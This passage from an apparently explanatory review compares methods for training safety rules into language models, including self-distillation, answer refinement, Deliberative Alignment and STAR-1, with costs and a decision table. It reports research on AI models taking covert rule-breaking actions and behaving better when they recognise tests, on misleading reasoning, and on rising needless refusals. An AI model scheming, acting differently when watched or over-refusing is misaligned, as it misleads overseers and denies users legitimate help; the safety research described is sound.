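The student's score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, fell only from 74.8% to 72.7%, compared with 57.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Leaving the model's own answers out of the teacher's training lowered the student's MathVista score to 64.6%. Training the teacher for five passes instead of two reduced the student's safety wins from 78% to 56%. The remedy scored lower than plain self-distillation on three of the six safety benchmarks (81% against 92%, 84% against 88%, and 98.8% against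 99.5%).

### The same rules in a prompt and in the weights

Wu and colleagues designed PolicyAlign to train a model on a document of safety rules (the "policy") before anybody has collected examples of good answers. GPT-5.4 reads the rules and writes requests that would break them. The student and teacher each answer these requests, and the researchers keep the requests where the rules make the biggest difference.

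The score for each request is the student's average log-probability per token for its own answer minus its average for the teacher's answer. If those averages are −0.4 and −1.9, the score is 1.5. A low score means that the student already answers much as the rules require. Selecting requests by this score cut successful jailbreaks of Qwen2.5-7B to 12%, compared with 26% when requests were chosen at random.

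The researchers also put the rules in the prompt of an untrained model, which makes their study a direct test of prompts against weights. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model fully answered, and an average score for general ability:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.3 / 92.0 / 24.7 | 31.5 / 94.4 / 43.8 | 23.9 / 96.4 / 51.8 |
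| Rules in the prompt | 8.2 / 68.8 / 25.1 | 19.3 / 85.2 / 44.9 | 7.5 / 82.4 / 50.3 |
| Supervised training | 5.6 / 73.2 / 21.2 | 8.0 / 81.6 / 38.0 | 3.6 / 80.0 / 46.7 |
| Self-distillation | 4.7 / 90.0 / 24.8 | 7.0 / 88.8 / 44.6 | 3.0 / 90.4 / 52.1 |

The trained student was safer than the original model with the rules in its prompt, and it refused less. This is surprising because the teacher started as that same model with those rules. One possible reason is that the teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training.

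The comparison with supervised training is harder to interpret because another model wrote the answers used in that training. Some of the lost ability may come from learning that model's style, as Xie and colleagues would predict.

Wen and colleagues saw answers get shorter in their experiment. Wu and colleagues used almost the same objective, but their models still answered most safe questions. They trained for only 50 steps, on text alone, with a teacher that changed over time, and any of these choices may have helped. But their main tests count correct solutions and refusals, so answers could have become shorter and less informative without affecting the scores. A developer should compare the length and helpfulness of ordinary answers before and after training.

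In the main results of the three text-only studies, self-distillation greatly reduced harm while average general ability fell by less than four points on every model. Needless refusals rose on every model. Wu and colleagues use the reverse divergence, Liu and colleagues the forward divergence, and Fu and colleagues an equal mixture of the two. Since all three got good results, the direction probably matters less than the quality of the teacher. None of the three tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

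### How much of a live gain survives

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a refinement procedure on live answers and then trained its results into the weights. They wanted to make answers to sensitive questions more helpful without making them less safe. The model first answers the question, then rewrites the question to bring out a legitimate need, and finally rewrites its answer to serve that need. For example, a question about how to make a neighbour's dog too ill to bark might become one about how to stop the barking without hurting the dog.

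For training, the researchers kept only the rewritten answers that an AI judge rated more helpful than the originals. They fine-tuned each model on its own rewrites, paired with the original questions, so the trained model can answer in one call instead of three. They tested seven open-weight models.

When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its answers live, the rewrites were more helpful than the originals in about 59% of comparisons and less helpful in 34%, averaged over the two datasets in proportion to their size. After training, the model won 89.7% of comparisons with its original self on held-out questions and lost 9.1%. The gain was probably larger after training because the training data was filtered to include only good rewrites, whereas the live procedure also delivers bad ones. The same judge chose the training data and graded the results, which may have exaggerated the gain, but two judges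 with no part in the filtering also preferred the trained models.

The improvement was significant for five of the seven models. Mistral 24B's live rewrites beat its first answers more often than they lost to them, by 22 points on one dataset and 6 on the other, but the trained model was no better than the original. Mistral 7B's live rewrites were usually worse than its first answers, so there was no improvement to train into the model. A developer should therefore test the loop on live answers before training, though a good result there doesn't guarantee that the training will work.

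Manoranjan and colleagues also trained the models on rewrites by a 122-billion-parameter teacher. Llama-3.1-8B reached an 83.4% win rate when trained on these, lower than when trained on its own rewrites. This agrees with the evidence from Distribution-Grounded Refinement that a model learns best from its own wording.

The study provides little evidence about reducing harm. The judge rated nearly all the safety comparisons as ties, before and after training, because most of the original answers were already safe refusals. The study does show that distillation can replace some of those refusals with useful answers.

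### Learning the rules and still reasoning about them

A developer can train rules into the weights and also have the model do extra work on each answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI did both in its o-series reasoning models. A model first received each prompt along with the relevant safety rules, and reasoned about the rules before answering. A judge that also had the rules selected the best examples. The researchers then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and the answers, so that it learned to recall the rules by itself.

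The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that had access to the rules but not to the model's reasoning. They hid the reasoning because rewarding good-looking reasoning might teach the model to write a misleading account of its decisions.

The resulting model still spends tokens on reasoning before each answer, but nobody has to supply the rules or run a separate critic. For draft A, the model might recall in its reasoning that advice must not harm animals and keep only the lawful suggestions. According to the paper, the models resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

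In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment to train models against covert rule-breaking. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide set of tests. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which made them behave better, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

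STAR-1 is a related method that needs much less training. It uses supervised training on about 1,000 examples of reasoning from written policies. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it reduced harmful answers to 9.0% but raised needless refusals to 21.7%, the highest rate of any method they tried. The models they tested were far smaller than OpenAI's and had no reinforcement learning afterwards. Still, training a small model to copy some well-reasoned refusals evidently isn't enough to teach it when to refuse.

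### The break-even point

In the earlier example, an answer with one round of refinement took 950 tokens, 550 more than the draft alone. If a developer generated 12,000 refined examples this way, they would take 12,000 × 950 = 11.4 million tokens. Running the loop on live answers would add that many tokens after 11.4 million ÷ 550, or about 20,700 answers. A busy service could produce that many answers in minutes, while an internal tool might need a year.

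As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. If each of the 12,000 rewrites has 400 tokens, one pass through them takes as much computation as reading another 14.4 million tokens. This raises the break-even point to about 47,000 answers, or 99,000 with three passes. These figures leave out evaluation, failed training runs and paying people to check the data, which may well cost more than the computation counted here.

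The break-even point also depends on how often the loop would run. If it refines only the 5% of drafts that a classifier flags, the average live answer takes 27.5 extra tokens. The developer would then need about 415,000 answers to save as many tokens as were used to generate the data, not counting training.

Self-distillation may need less data. Wu and colleagues trained for 50 steps on 6,400 sampled answers of at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 3.3 million tokens in total. About 6,000 live answers would use that many extra tokens, though in training the teacher must also process each sample, and choosing the requests takes further computation.

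These figures apply only if the rules stay the same. If the developer revises them every month and retrains each time, the savings from each retraining have to cover its cost within a month.

### What distillation loses

A critic that runs at deployment produces a written critique of each answer. After distillation, the developer has critiques from the training data but none for the answer a user complains about. Deliberative Alignment preserves some of this record in the model's reasoning, although that reasoning may not reliably explain the answer.

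Changing a rule also takes longer. With self-distillation, the developer has to generate requests that would break the new rule, train the model, and repeat the tests for harm, over-refusal and general ability. Withdrawing a rule could be harder than adding one, because the model may have generalised from it in ways nobody wrote down. Wu and colleagues leave revised and conflicting rules to future work. In the meantime, a developer can put a new rule in the prompt or the critic's instructions immediately, and train it into the weights once it has proved useful.

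The trained behaviour may also not last. Xie and colleagues found that training on just ten safety examples raised s1.1-7B's rate of safe answers from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. Since so few examples were needed to produce refusals, a small amount of further training might also remove them.

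*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples was enough to undo much of its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets also weakened it, though less. A company that fine-tunes a safe model to write in its house style could therefore make the model less safe by accident.

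Developers can mix safety examples into later training and repeat the harm tests after every stage. They can also run a separate critic model alongside the policy, since retraining the policy doesn't change the critic's weights. A policy that criticises its own answers may lose both its safe behaviour and its ability to criticise when it is retrained. None of these precautions protects an open-weight model once other people retrain it.

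### Choosing for a particular situation

The choices in this table assume that the developer has already tested the refinement loop and found that it improves answers.

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack has just appeared | Live critic or a rule in the prompt | It takes effect as soon as somebody edits the text |
| Customers need different rules | Live critic with separate instructions | One set of weights can serve them all |
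| The service will give only a few thousand answers before the rules change | Live loop | Training would not pay for itself |
| Traffic is heavy and the rules are stable | On-policy self-distillation | It adds no tokens to live answers and has a small safety tax in tests so far |
| The only safety data comes from another model | Restate it in the policy's own words, then use supervised training | The original wording can badly damage reasoning |
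| Most drafts are harmful, and an outside judge has checked the rewrites | DPO on rewrites against drafts | In Gallego's test it beat supervised training on the rewrites |
| The constitution makes the teacher terse or quick to refuse | Fine-tune the teacher first, or keep the loop live | The student would learn the same habit |
| The policy is a reasoning model that faces many borderline requests | Deliberative Alignment | It can apply the rules to each case without a separate critic |
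| The developer will release the weights | Training, followed by tests after further fine-tuning | Users can run the model without any live critic |
| A wrong answer could do severe harm | Training plus a separate live check | The check can catch some failures that training leaves |
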